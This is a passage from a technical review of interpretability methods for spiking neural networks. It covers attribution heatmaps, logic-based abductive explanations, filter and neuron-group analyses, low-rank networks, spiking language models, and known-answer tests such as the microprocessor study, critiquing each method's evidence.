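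A more basic problem is that the formula contains neither the predicted class nor any of the weights after the chosen layer. Replacing all the later weights of a feedforward network with random numbers would ruin its predictions but leave the heatmap unchanged. The heatmap shows where neurons are active, and the decision may or may not depend on those places. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *EventRPG*, writing that the maps "are not related to the network's predictions".

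Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, tested the Spike Activation Map by deleting input spikes in order of their score and measuring how quickly the network's performance fell. On CIFAR10 photos converted into spikes, deleting the highest-ranked spikes first did less damage than deleting spikes at random, whichever layer the map came from. Deleting the lowest-ranked spikes first did more damage than random deletion. But on hand gestures recorded with an event camera, deleting the highest-ranked spikes first did more damage than deleting the lowest-ranked first.

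The results of Sun and colleagues are similarly mixed. They used each heatmap as a mask over the input and measured how far the network's output fell, so a lower number is better. On a set of object recordings, the Spike Activation Map scored 22.3 and their own best method scored 4.2. On a set of recorded actions, the Spike Activation Map scored 8.2, better than their best method at 10.7. This is probably because an event camera only records change. If the only thing moving is an arm, the busiest part of the input is also the part that matters, so a map of activity happens to be a decent explanation.

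### Weights, silence and stored potential

Temporal Spike Attribution, described in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023), multiplies the same decaying spike scores by the weights from layer to layer, then by the probability that the network gives each class. Because weights can be negative, an input can now count against a class as well as for it.

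One version of the method also scores neurons that do not spike. Each gets a small negative score, $-1/B$ in a layer of $B$ neurons, with the same decay over time. This might matter in one of the test tasks, where two sensors are each on or off and the four combinations are the four classes. An explanation of the class "first sensor on, second sensor off" is incomplete unless it includes the second sensor's silence.

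To test the scores, Nguyen and colleagues inverted the highest-scoring stretches of input one after another and plotted the network's accuracy as it fell. A small area under this curve means that the method found what the network was using:

| Method | Smallest network | Deepest network |
|---|---|---|
| Spike Activation Map | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Temporal Spike Attribution, spikes only | 0.40 | 0.81 |
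| Temporal Spike Attribution, with silence | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Counting the absence of spikes helped a lot. Weights alone helped in the smallest network but hardly at all in the deepest, which has only three layers. Repeatedly multiplying positive and negative numbers makes the scores shrink and flip sign. Nguyen and colleagues say the method is not mature enough to use yet. They got similar results with sensor data from two people's homes.

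Their other main result is less impressive than it looks. They shuffled every stretch of input that had a score of exactly zero, and with the silence-counting version nearly all predictions stayed the same. But that version gives a nonzero score to almost all of the input, including the silent stretches, so there was probably very little to shuffle.

Temporal Spike Attribution also ignores the membrane potentials of hidden neurons, so it can't distinguish a neuron that just missed its threshold from one that never came close. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) uses even less of the network's state. It explains why a detector flagged an input as unlike the training data by multiplying the spike counts from a late layer back through the weights to the input, which discards the timing of the spikes.

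Sun and colleagues do follow the potential, passing a fixed amount of credit backward from the output. At each time step, they split a neuron's credit between the potential left over from the previous step and the new input, in proportion to their size. When the neuron from the opening table fires at step 4, it has 0.732 left over and receives 0.3, so 71% of the credit goes back to step 3 and 29% to the new input. Repeating this gives the inputs at steps 1 to 4 shares of 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%, which equal their shares of the final potential.

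However, an input's fair share of the credit does not predict what happens if that input is removed. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives two inputs of 1.2 at the same moment. Each gets half the credit, but the neuron would still fire without either one of them.

### Gradients through a threshold

Bitar and colleagues use the surrogate gradient directly. They explain the number of spikes from the winning output neuron by computing how that count would change if a spike appeared or disappeared at each place and time in the input.

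They also adapt integrated gradients, a standard method for dense networks that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For a photo, the path goes through brighter and brighter versions of the image, each encoded as spikes. An event recording can't be dimmed because each spike is either present or absent, so the path includes more and more of the recording's time steps instead.

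This worked very well on the gesture recordings. Deleting fewer than 5% of the possible spike locations, chosen by score, removed the network's preference for its original answer, and inserting that few into an empty recording restored it. On photos, integrated gradients outperformed the Spike Activation Map. Two methods that repeatedly cover parts of the image, without using the network's internals, found the important pixels better still, but they took 13 and 50 seconds per heatmap, compared with 1.5 seconds for integrated gradients. The heatmaps also depended heavily on the spike code. They showed clear clusters when each pixel fired once, but were mostly noise with random spike trains.

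Bitar and colleagues concluded that their methods "provide true attribution scores", although they listed inaccuracies in the surrogate gradient as something to fix. Later work suggests that these inaccuracies are substantial. In an analysis that replaces the spike with a smooth curve so that there is a true gradient to compare with, *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the surrogate gradient points further from the true one as layers are added. *A Closer Look at Knowledge Distillation in Spiking Neural Network Training* (2025) argues that surrogate gradients bias Grad-CAM heatmaps, so it uses the Spike Activation Map instead. This removes the bias from gradients, but the resulting map is not linked to the prediction.

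In a dense network, the scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the blank one, which is the main reason for using the method. In spiking networks, the size of the error in this sum is known for one small case. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot, 2026) checked the sum in small spiking transformers, which use the same general design as language models. These models classify CIFAR10 photos with 64% accuracy, and the sum differed from the change in output by a median of 24%.

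Any hard threshold causes this problem, not only spikes. Sotero and colleagues also tested a version without spiking neurons, whose attention links (the connections that let one part of the image influence another) were still either on or off. The scores for that network were off by 27%. Spiking networks contain many hard thresholds, so in this respect they are harder to explain than ordinary dense networks.

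### What a removal test rewards

Scores that don't add up can still rank the inputs usefully, and the usual check is a removal test like the ones above. Removing part of an image, however, requires putting something in its place, such as black, gray or a blurred version of the same patch.

Sotero and colleagues show how much this choice matters. Among the methods they compared is Shapley sampling, which adds patches to an image in many random orders and gives each patch the average change it causes. This also needs a stand-in for the patches that are not there yet. The table gives the area under the curve of the network's confidence as patches disappear in order of score, so lower is better:

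| Method | Test uses black | Test uses blur | Test uses gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling with black | 0.121 | 0.390 | 0.228 |
| Shapley sampling with blur | 0.208 | 0.204 | 0.186 |
| Shapley sampling with gray | 0.206 | 0.343 | 0.106 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.196 | 0.408 | 0.247 |
| Thermal integration | 0.168 | 0.370 | 0.201 |
| Random order | 0.404 | 0.568 | 0.426 |

In every column, the version of Shapley sampling that uses the same stand-in as the test scores best. A method may therefore win a removal test partly because it shares the test's stand-in. Integrated gradients still beat random order by a wide margin, so its ranking contains real information even though the sums are wrong. A result worse than random order, like the Spike Activation Map's on photos, is harder to attribute to the choice of stand-in, because the random order was tested with the same one.

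Sotero and colleagues propose a method called thermal integration. It leaves the image unchanged and makes the neurons and attention links of every patch fire at random, at their usual average rate. It then reduces the randomness patch by patch in small stages and credits each change in the output to the patch it has just adjusted. The scores add up exactly to the total change in the output, and the method ranked fourth or better out of ten on all six tests. It needs 13,328 runs of the network per image, and the results are still noisy. Heatmaps from two halves of the same set of random samples had a correlation of only 0.63.

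### Explaining a dense stand-in

Another option is to avoid thresholds by explaining a different network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks* (Jung, 2026) converts a trained spiking network into a dense one with the same weights, then applies SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values. The dense version detected malicious network traffic with up to 87% accuracy. On records from people with depression, it identified anxiety and diet as triggers, in line with earlier findings.

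This is weak evidence about the spiking networks themselves. Two models that each get 87% of yes-or-no cases right can disagree on as many as 26% of them, and an explanation of the dense model doesn't explain a decision that the spiking model made differently. Plausible triggers aren't enough either, because a plausible model may not be the one that made the decision. Jung reports consistent overlap between the two models, but also scarce and unbalanced clinical data. A proof that both networks compute the same function would make this approach sound. The exact conversions in the previous section come with such a proof, so for those networks any method for finding the important inputs of the dense network also works for the spiking one.

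### Explanations with a guarantee

All of these methods produce scores, but a low score for an input does not guarantee that changing it will leave the decision unchanged. Kar and colleagues get a guarantee by making the network simple enough to describe completely in logic.

Kar and colleagues' networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images. Each network has 784 input neurons, one hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons, and output neurons that stand for digits. The neurons have no leak and reset to zero after a spike. Networks that only distinguish 1, 5 and 9 have weights of 0 or 1, and those for all ten digits also have weights of −1. When the images are presented as random spike trains over 4 to 16 time steps, the three-digit networks classify about 94 to 95% of them correctly and the ten-digit networks about 91 to 92%. Kar and colleagues acknowledge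 that binary networks need considerably more neurons than other networks to reach the same accuracy.

Take a neuron with a threshold of 2 that has connections of weight 1 from pixels a, b and c. If nothing is stored in its potential, it fires exactly when

$$(a \text{ and } b) \text{ or } (a \text{ and } c) \text{ or } (b \text{ and } c)$$

If the neuron has 1 left over from the previous step, it fires when a, b or c is on. If it fired at the previous step, nothing is left over and the longer formula applies again. Kar and colleagues write one such equation for every neuron at every time step, and prove that a pattern of spikes satisfies all the equations if and only if the network can produce it.

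The next step is to find an *abductive explanation* of the output, which is a set of pixel values from the actual image that guarantees the output no matter what the other pixels are. The set must also be minimal, so that leaving out any one of its pixels would break the guarantee. In the example, if a, b and c are all on and nothing is stored, any two of them together explain the spike.

The search for an explanation works by deletion:

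1. Start with the values of all 784 pixels, which certainly guarantee the output.
2. Free one pixel, and ask an automated solver whether any setting of the free pixels could now change the output.
3. If not, leave the pixel free. If so, put it back.
4. Go on to the next pixel, until every pixel has had its turn.

In the example, the algorithm can free a, because b and c still guarantee the spike. It can't then free b or c, so it returns those two. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm frees inputs, and it is not always the smallest possible explanation. If a neuron fires when a is on or when b and c are both on, an algorithm that frees a first will return b and c, even though a alone is enough to make the neuron fire.

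Kar and colleagues used two kinds of solver. A SAT solver handles pure true-or-false logic, in which the equation for a neuron has to cover every combination of inputs that reaches the threshold. For a neuron with 100 connected pixels and a threshold of 10, there are 17 trillion combinations of ten pixels alone. An SMT solver can also do arithmetic, so the same condition becomes a single inequality, such as $a + b + c + \text{stored} \geq 2$. The average results were:

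| Digits | Hidden neurons | SAT search | SMT search | Pixels in explanation | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 8 | 11.1 hours | 3 minutes | 98 | 12.5% |
| 1, 5, 9 | 16 | 5.8 hours | 8 minutes | 214 | 27% |
| 1, 5, 9 | 32 | 10.7 hours | 8 minutes | 164 | 21% |
| All ten | 32 | not reported | 60 minutes | 280 | 36% |
| All ten | 64 | not reported | 47 minutes | 432 | 55% |
| All ten | 128 | not reported | 16 minutes | 437 | 56% |

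This is the strongest evidence so far that causes can be traced in a trained spiking network and that the effects of interventions can be predicted correctly. Unlike any of the scoring methods, the explanation guarantees that the output will stay the same if someone changes any combination of the pixels outside it at that time step.

But the explanations are very long. A list of 437 pixels is more than half the image, and it includes blank pixels as well as inked ones. I suspect the explanations are long mostly because they are guaranteed to hold however the remaining pixels are filled in. An explanation with 98 pixels leaves 686 free, and there are roughly $10^{206}$ ways of filling those in, nearly all of which look like static. A person who asks why the network classified an image as a 5 probably only cares about images that look like digits. An explanation that held for those might be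 much shorter, but someone would first have to define in logic what looks like a digit. The current explanations also have to account for every output neuron that stayed silent at that step, as well as the one that fired.

It is hard to tell how the search would scale. With three digits, the SMT search took more than twice as long for 16 or 32 hidden neurons as for 8, but with all ten digits the largest network was the fastest. Kar and colleagues say the method scales because the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. But each step is a call to the solver, and the time a call takes can grow exponentially in the worst case.

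### The comparison with SHAP

Kar and colleagues also ran SHAP on their networks. SHAP estimates each pixel's importance by sampling inputs, without using the weights. Some pixels have a weight of zero to every hidden neuron, so they cannot affect the output. On average, these made up 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant. The figure was 57% with 10,000 samples and 37% with a million. An abductive explanation never includes such a pixel, because the algorithm can always free it.

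This is a real but fairly narrow failure of SHAP as people use it. The errors shrink with more samples, which suggests that they are mostly sampling noise, and their number depends on the cutoff for calling a pixel relevant. Anyone who can read the weights could also easily delete the disconnected pixels from SHAP's list. The comparison does not show whether SHAP ranks the connected pixels correctly, which is the harder problem.

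### What the guarantee holds fixed

Kar and colleagues explain the output at one time step using only the pixels at that step, while the neurons' potentials also depend on earlier steps. In their equations, the potential left over from the previous step is a given number and not something the solver can vary. So the earlier potentials appear to be fixed at their values from the actual run, although the paper never says so. (The equations do have a variable for whether the neuron fired one step earlier, which decides whether the leftover potential counts.)

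The explanation can therefore leave out earlier inputs that the spike depended on. Suppose the neuron with a threshold of 2 already has 1 stored when pixel a comes on. The explanation for the spike is just a, even though the neuron would not have spiked without the earlier input that left the 1 behind. For a network that runs for 16 steps, a complete causal explanation would require searching through 12,544 pixel values instead of 784, with the potentials as unknowns.

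Kar and colleagues also kept the problem manageable by leaving out the leak, which makes the translation into logic harder, and avoiding timing codes, which need more time steps. So the method works on spiking networks that lack most of the features that distinguish them from dense networks.

Similar methods exist for networks that don't spike. Kar and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2020), who find the same kind of explanation for binary networks, and Ignatiev and colleagues (2019), who do so for networks with real-valued weights, also on a three-digit version of MNIST. Half of the twelve networks that Kar and colleagues trained process each image for only one time step. Their neurons start with empty potentials and have no later step to carry potential over to, so these networks compute exactly what an ordinary binary network with the same weights and thresholds would.

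## Finding what the neurons of trained spiking networks compute

Explaining a single decision doesn't show what a network has learned in general. For that, researchers have to work out what its neurons respond to and how the network combines their responses. A whole field does this for dense networks, but *SVEBI* (De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues, 2025) calls such research "almost non-existent" for spiking networks. The three notable earlier works it lists are the attribution methods of Kim and Panda, Nguyen and colleagues, and Bitar and colleagues.

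### Filters that matter for a class

De Laet and colleagues adapted a method for dense image classifiers. Both kinds of classifier consist largely of filters, and a filter is a set of neurons that look for the same small pattern at every spot in the image. The aim is to find a short list of filters for each class. The method records every filter's spikes for every training image, averages them over time and reduces them to one number per filter and image. It then looks for weights that turn these numbers into a prediction of the network's own answer:

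$$\text{score for a class} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Here $x_1$ is the activity of filter 1, and the score should be 1 if the network chooses the class and 0 if it doesn't. The absolute values of the weights must add up to no more than a fixed limit. A tight limit pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the filters with nonzero weights count as relevant to the class.

De Laet and colleagues tried this on two networks. The smaller, with two convolutional layers, classifies 98.79% of MNIST digits correctly. The larger, with 16, gets 89.83% right on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photos of 50 kinds of animal. Silencing the filters relevant to a class lowered accuracy on that class more than silencing the same number of random filters, at every limit they tried. This intervention is better evidence than a picture that looks right. But in the animal network, 318 of the 392 relevant filters were in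 the last convolutional layer. A stricter test would draw the random filters from the same layers as the relevant ones, since a filter close to the output may matter more whatever it detects.

To see what a filter detects, they took the 100 images that activate it most, cropped each one around the spot where the filter was most active, and averaged the crops. The averages show fur patterns for tigers and zebras and a horned head for the ox. For polar bears and dolphins, some averages show the animal's surroundings, so the network probably recognizes dolphins partly by the water. Averaging would hide that a filter is polysemantic, because the unrelated things it responds to would blur together.

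SVEBI can also use the relevant filters to make heatmaps for single images, with mixed results. On the animal photos, SVEBI scored 0.76 and integrated gradients 0.36 in a test that inserts the highest-ranked pixels first, where higher is better. In a test that deletes those pixels first, where lower is better, SVEBI scored 0.20 and integrated gradients 0.13. On the digits, SVEBI again did better on insertion and integrated gradients on deletion.

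We can learn little about spiking from any of this. The animal network started with the weights of a dense network already trained to classify photos, so it may have inherited many of its filters from that network. Averaging over time also discards any information the spikes' timing could add, which De Laet and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Groups of neurons that fire together

Maria Papadopouli's team studied groups of neurons instead of filters. The main network in *Rare Events, Real Signals* is a spiking ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with spiking neurons in place of ReLU units. It has 11.2 million parameters and correctly classifies 72.18% of the photos in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It processes each photo over four time steps. As mentioned earlier, its activity is sparse, although nothing in its training explicitly rewarded sparseness.

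For each neuron, the researchers looked for neurons in the previous layer that tend to fire at the same time steps. Suppose two neurons each fire at 2% of all steps. By chance, 2% of each one's spikes would coincide with the other's, and their correlation score would be 0. If half of their spikes coincide, the score is 0.48. To decide which scores are significant, the researchers shifted the spike trains by random amounts 150 times and kept the pairs whose real score was more than four standard deviations above the shifted ones. Between 7% and 14% of pairs passed, depending on the layer. With about 8,000 recorded neurons per layer, a typical neuron's group has roughly 500 to 1,000 members. (This is functional connectivity in the sense of correlated activity. It need not match the wiring.)

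The number of group members that fire together predicts fairly well whether the neuron itself fires. On average, the neuron stays nearly silent until about 16% of its group is active, which happens in only about 8% of time steps. Above that point its firing probability climbs steeply, and the whole curve looks like a ReLU:

$$\text{firing probability} \approx \max(0,\; a \times \text{count} - b)$$

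The same group had found curves of this shape in the visual cortex of mice. In the spiking network, the curve fits some layers much better than others. When the researchers checked whether the slopes were stable across four batches of images, they left out neurons that the curve fitted poorly. That removed only 11 neurons in the last pair of layers, but 2,424 in the first pair and 5,946 in the middle pair.

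A neuron is most informative in the rare moments when much of its group fires. Each neuron has a preferred class, the one its spikes carry the most information about. In the last layer, the more of a neuron's group fires, the closer the photo's class tends to be to the preferred one. But a typical neuron responds strongly to more than one class. It does so in 8% of time steps, or 3,200 of the 40,000 in the test. Each class fills only 400 steps, so at least seven-eighths of the strong responses must be to other classes, though these may be related to the preferred one.

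The most important result for interpretability is that knowing exactly which group members were active predicted a neuron's firing only slightly better than knowing how many were active. The researchers trained several kinds of classifier to predict whether a neuron would fire at a given time step. They gave some classifiers only the number of active group members and told others exactly which members were active.

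If the count is what matters, the neuron works like a dense unit, because the formula above describes a ReLU unit with equal weights on all its inputs. The formula gives the same output for all of the about $10^{94}$ ways that 80 neurons out of 500 can fire. This makes the neuron's description shorter, because nobody has to decode patterns of spikes. But an analyst would then have a network of ReLU-like units, and would face the same problem as with a dense network.

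The count could also predict well because the members of a group respond to similar images and so carry much the same information. Any large sample of them would then predict about as well. Unlike the count, the network does not weight all members equally.

All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers selected the group members because they fire when the neuron fires, so it is not surprising that the number of active members predicts its firing. The check on four batches of images doesn't fully address this, because the groups came from the same images. Many members also have no connection to the neuron. In a network like this one, silencing a neuron in the previous layer can't affect a neuron it doesn't connect to, however strongly the two correlate. An analyst therefore can't use the groups to predict what an ablation would do, and the researchers leave such experiments to future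 work.

They ran one control, shuffling the trained weights within each layer. The deeper layers then no longer formed coherent groups. In the early and middle layers, about as many pairs of neurons were significantly correlated as before, but the ReLU-like curves disappeared. This suggests that the curves depend on what the network learned and that the correlations by themselves mostly don't. But after shuffling, fewer than 40% of neurons stayed active in one of the two pairs of layers they show, and fewer than 10% in the other. The curves might have disappeared only because the network barely fired. A better control would also adjust the thresholds until the shuffled network fired as often as the original.

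A neuron's activity can also be a misleading guide to its function. *Distributing task-related neural activity across a cortical network through task-independent connections* (2023) trained only some of the neurons in a spiking network to produce slow waves, and the activity spread to other neurons through connections that the training had not changed. Recordings from those other neurons would show activity related to the task, even though the neurons had learned nothing.

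### Earlier comparisons with dense networks

Whole layers of spiking networks also resemble those of dense networks. Li, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient*, compared spiking and dense versions of the same image classifiers using centered kernel alignment. For one layer of each network, this measure calculates how similarly the layer responds to the two images in every pair, then compares the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means both layers group the images in the same way, and 0 means the groupings are unrelated.

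In a 20-layer spiking network trained on CIFAR10, most layers scored above 0.5 for similarity to their dense counterparts. When Li and colleagues made the networks eight times wider, almost all layers scored above 0.8. The accuracy gap between the spiking and dense networks also shrank, from 1.39 percentage points at the normal width to 0.05 at sixteen times the width.

Running the network for 128 steps instead of 4 hardly changed the scores, and responses in the early layers were almost the same at every step. Running the first third of the network for a single step lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less, while doing the same to the last third lowered it by two to four points.

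The exceptions included networks with 164 layers, where many scores fell below 0.2. The networks have shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, and the similarity jumped back to nearly 1 after each shortcut. Part of the similarity may therefore come from signals that both networks simply pass along from early layers. On one dataset of event-camera recordings, scores fell from 0.9 in the early layers to 0.5 in the late ones. Li and colleagues point out that their training method resembles the one for dense networks, and that their spiking networks received the same still image at every step. Networks with local learning rules or inputs that change over time might differ more.

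Even a perfect score would not mean that two networks are equally easy to read neuron by neuron. Suppose two layers, each with two neurons, respond to three pictures as follows:

| Picture | Layer A, neuron 1 | Layer A, neuron 2 | Layer B, neuron 1 | Layer B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Trumpet | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The relative distances between the pictures are identical in both layers, so the similarity score is exactly 1. But each neuron in layer A has one meaning, while the first neuron in layer B responds equally to dogs and trumpets. Li and colleagues' results therefore make it less likely that the spiking networks found a simpler overall solution, but they don't show whether individual spiking neurons have clearer meanings.

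### Recovering an algorithm

The clearest case of extracting an algorithm from a trained spiking network comes from an open online project of 31 researchers. In *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction*, Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues (2025) describe networks that learned to tell where a sound comes from. A tone from the left reaches the left ear first, so the sound wave in the right ear lags slightly behind. The networks have to estimate this lag, which the researchers express as an angle between −90° and 90°.

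Dan Goodman analyzed a version with 100 input neurons per ear, eight hidden leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 12 outputs, one for each range of angles. Each input neuron receives the sound with its own fixed delay. After training, the network's average error was about 2.6°.

Such a network might work the way a classic theory from 1948 describes. Each neuron receives signals from the two ears with different delays. It fires most when the signals arrive together, which happens when the delays exactly make up for the lag between the ears. The network seemed to fit this theory at first, since it became more accurate when the hidden neurons' potentials leaked faster. Faster leaking makes a neuron more sensitive to spikes that arrive together.

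Goodman found that it does nearly the opposite. Each hidden neuron fires quickly for most sounds but slows down for sounds near one angle, and these eight angles are evenly spaced. A hidden neuron that slows down at 30° inhibits the output for 30° and excites outputs for angles further away. When a sound comes from 30°, this neuron slows down and stops inhibiting the 30° output, so that output becomes the strongest. The method resembles an old theory of hearing in which the brain subtracts one ear's signal from the other's at various delays and looks for the delay at which they cancel.

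One bell-shaped dip, with three adjustable numbers, describes how all eight hidden neurons respond to the angle $\alpha$:

$$\text{firing rate} = a + b\,e^{-(\alpha - \alpha_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the angle at which neuron $i$ slows down most, and $b$ is negative. A second curve with three more parameters gives the weights from the hidden neurons to the outputs. These six parameters reproduce the network's response curves well. They replace 896 weights according to the paper, or 1,696 counting the input weights from both ears. Goodman concludes that the solution is "largely understood", which seems fair.

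The account can also be tested. If it is right, silencing the hidden neuron with its slow spot at 30° should make the network output angles near 30° too often, because nothing would hold that output back. Participants in an early workshop silenced hidden neurons one at a time, but they report only that some neurons never fire and that removing those does no harm.

The algorithm does not depend on precise spike times. Goodman could predict the hidden neurons' behavior very well from firing rates alone, as long as the rates followed the rise and fall of the sound wave. Counting each input neuron's spikes over the whole sound would not be enough, because a lag shifts the spikes without changing their number. In hindsight, this result was inevitable, because the input neurons fire at random around their rates and only one layer of spiking neurons follows them, so the network has no precise timing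 to use. The spoken-digit networks of Yu, Sun and Goodman, which do use timing, would be a harder test of this kind of analysis.

The analysis probably succeeded mainly because the network was small, though it also helped that the task has one input variable and decades of theory behind it. The solution the network learned also depended on which connections it was allowed. When another participant allowed only excitatory connections from the inputs, the trained network looked more like the 1948 theory.

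Larger networks can also have short descriptions if their wiring is simple enough. In a low-rank network, a few patterns generate the whole weight matrix. In the simplest case, the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$$\frac{m_i \, n_j}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. Each neuron's activity, multiplied by its own $n_j$, goes into a common total, and every neuron receives that total multiplied by its own $m_i$. So a single number determines what all the neurons receive from each other. A network of 12,500 neurons has more than 156 million possible connections, but this rule needs only 25,000 numbers.

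Researchers developed the theory of low-rank networks for units that send continuous firing rates. Cimeša, Ciric and Ostojic (2023), in *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure*, tested whether it still holds for spikes. They added a weak low-rank pattern to the random connections among 12,500 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The theory correctly predicted the few directions in which the network's activity would move, even when the network's average firing rate stayed constant. The predictions held as long as they averaged the spikes over a longer time than the neurons' own memory. They then used the theory to build spiking networks that compute. *Approximating nonlinear functions with latent boundaries in low-rank excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* (2023) similarly finds that low-rank rate networks can approximate the spiking networks it studies.

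These researchers chose the low-rank wiring themselves, so they had no hidden algorithm to recover. Others have trained dense recurrent networks while keeping the weights low-rank. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) explains that the computation then reduces to a few variables, however many neurons the network has. The same approach might work for spiking networks, but if it produced a short description, the constraint would be much of the reason.

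There is also a good reason to describe the population rather than individual spikes. *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks* (2025) notes that in some spiking networks, single neurons' spike times can vary widely from trial to trial while the output stays the same. A complete list of the spikes that led to that output would then differ on the next trial.

Researchers have shown less about trained spiking networks, which don't start from a simple design. *Task success in trained spiking neural network models* (2026) compares recurrent networks that learned a task with ones that failed, and reports that success coincides with "cross-stimulus-modulated inhibition". This correlation suggests where to look, but silencing that inhibition would be a more direct test. For memory, *Storing overlapping associative memories on latent manifolds in low-rank spiking networks* (2024)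 describes a designed network whose activity moves along a low-dimensional surface. There seem to be no published lesion studies of trained spiking memory networks. Such studies would show whether the network depends on the neurons that appear to store something.

### Spiking language models

A common way to find meaningful features in dense language models is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. In the earlier example of superposition, a good sparse autoencoder would list three patterns: neuron A alone (dogs), neuron B alone (bicycles), and A with B (trumpets). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that such patterns can be more interpretable than individual neurons but aren't unique, because different lists can describe the same activity.

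Nobody seems to have published a study that applies sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis to a spiking transformer or language model, including the large brain-inspired models in *SpikingBrain* (2025). Simpler tests also seem to be missing, such as scoring how easily a neuron can be labeled, which *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does for a non-spiking model. So there is no direct evidence on whether a spiking language model is easier to interpret than a dense one.

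Many of these models would also make poor test cases because they borrow heavily from dense networks. According to *NeuronSpark* (2026), SpikeBERT and SpikeLM learned by imitating BERT, a dense language model, and SpikingMamba adds spikes to a pretrained dense model. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) notes that SpikeLM and SpikeLLM also keep some non-spiking parts, including standard attention. Any clear features found in one of these models might come from the dense model it learned from.

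An analyst would also have to decide what to record. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) describes SpikeGPT as having continuous internal states as well as spikes, so a sparse autoencoder trained only on the spikes would miss part of the computation. *Rethinking the Tradeoff Between Temporal Encoding and Nonlinear Computation* (2026) describes language representations as "dense, signed, and context-dependent", and covers codes in which spikes have different weights or separate positive and negative channels. Spike counts can be misleading in such codes, because two neurons with the same count could be sending very different values.

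NeuronSpark itself would be a better subject. It has 1.1 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from random starting weights without copying or imitating a dense model. They used only 2.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), very little for a model of that size. A model that has learned less may have fewer features to find, so a fair comparison would need a dense model that predicts text equally well.

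## Testing analysis methods on systems whose workings are known

We don't have a known correct account of how a trained spiking network works, so it is hard to tell a correct analysis from one that is merely plausible. A known-answer test tries the analysis on a system that people already understand. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined biologists applying their usual methods to a transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They sort the parts by shape and color, then remove them one at a time. Someone finds that removing a certain wire stops the music, and the antenna it leads to becomes the Most Important Component. Another laboratory shows that some radios play without the antenna but need a certain graphite object, and the two camps argue until someone finds the switch that determines which of the two a radio uses. These biologists could repair a radio with a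 burned-out part, but not one that is out of tune, because the problem wouldn't show in the parts' appearance or connections. An engineer could repair both. Lazebnik thinks this is because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for circuits and biologists don't have one for cells.

### A microprocessor as the test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a test of this kind on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Their simulation of the chip showed the state of each of its 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors" and recorded ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no joystick, so the recordings show only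 the games starting up.

Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The part that adds bytes is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether popular neuroscience methods would lead toward this description.

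The first analysis used the wiring diagram to cluster the transistors around three of the registers into types according to their connections. Some types matched real functions, such as storing a value from one clock tick to the next. But physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and the clusters didn't show how the processor works.

Next came lesions. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame:

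| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors perform simple functions, such as adding, that any game can use, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". A hypothetical case shows how one could seem specific to a game. When a chip adds two bytes, it carries a 1 into the highest bit if the lower seven bits add up to 128 or more. A game that adds only small numbers while starting up never needs this carry. A game that adds 100 and 60 does, and without it would get 32 instead of 160. A lesion that blocks the carry would therefore stop only the second game, although the circuit has no special connection with it. A fourth game might need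 the carry too, but no one could tell that from the lesion data.

For the tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and related each transistor's firing rate to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had a clear preferred brightness. None of the five examples in the paper is directly involved in setting the brightness, and their tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. A researcher who saw the same tuning in neurons might conclude that the neurons encode brightness.

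The correlations were misleading in another way. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that they act independently, but the number that switched on together in a sample of 64 didn't fit that assumption at all. Real neurons show a similar combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong overall coordination, which researchers often treat as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip produced this pattern even though its transistors interact in a very simple way.

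Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over regions of the chip to imitate local field potentials, the voltages an electrode records from many neurons at once. Each region had its own rhythms, with a mix of frequencies that resembled a brain's. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation, and researchers can learn little from them about where information flows.

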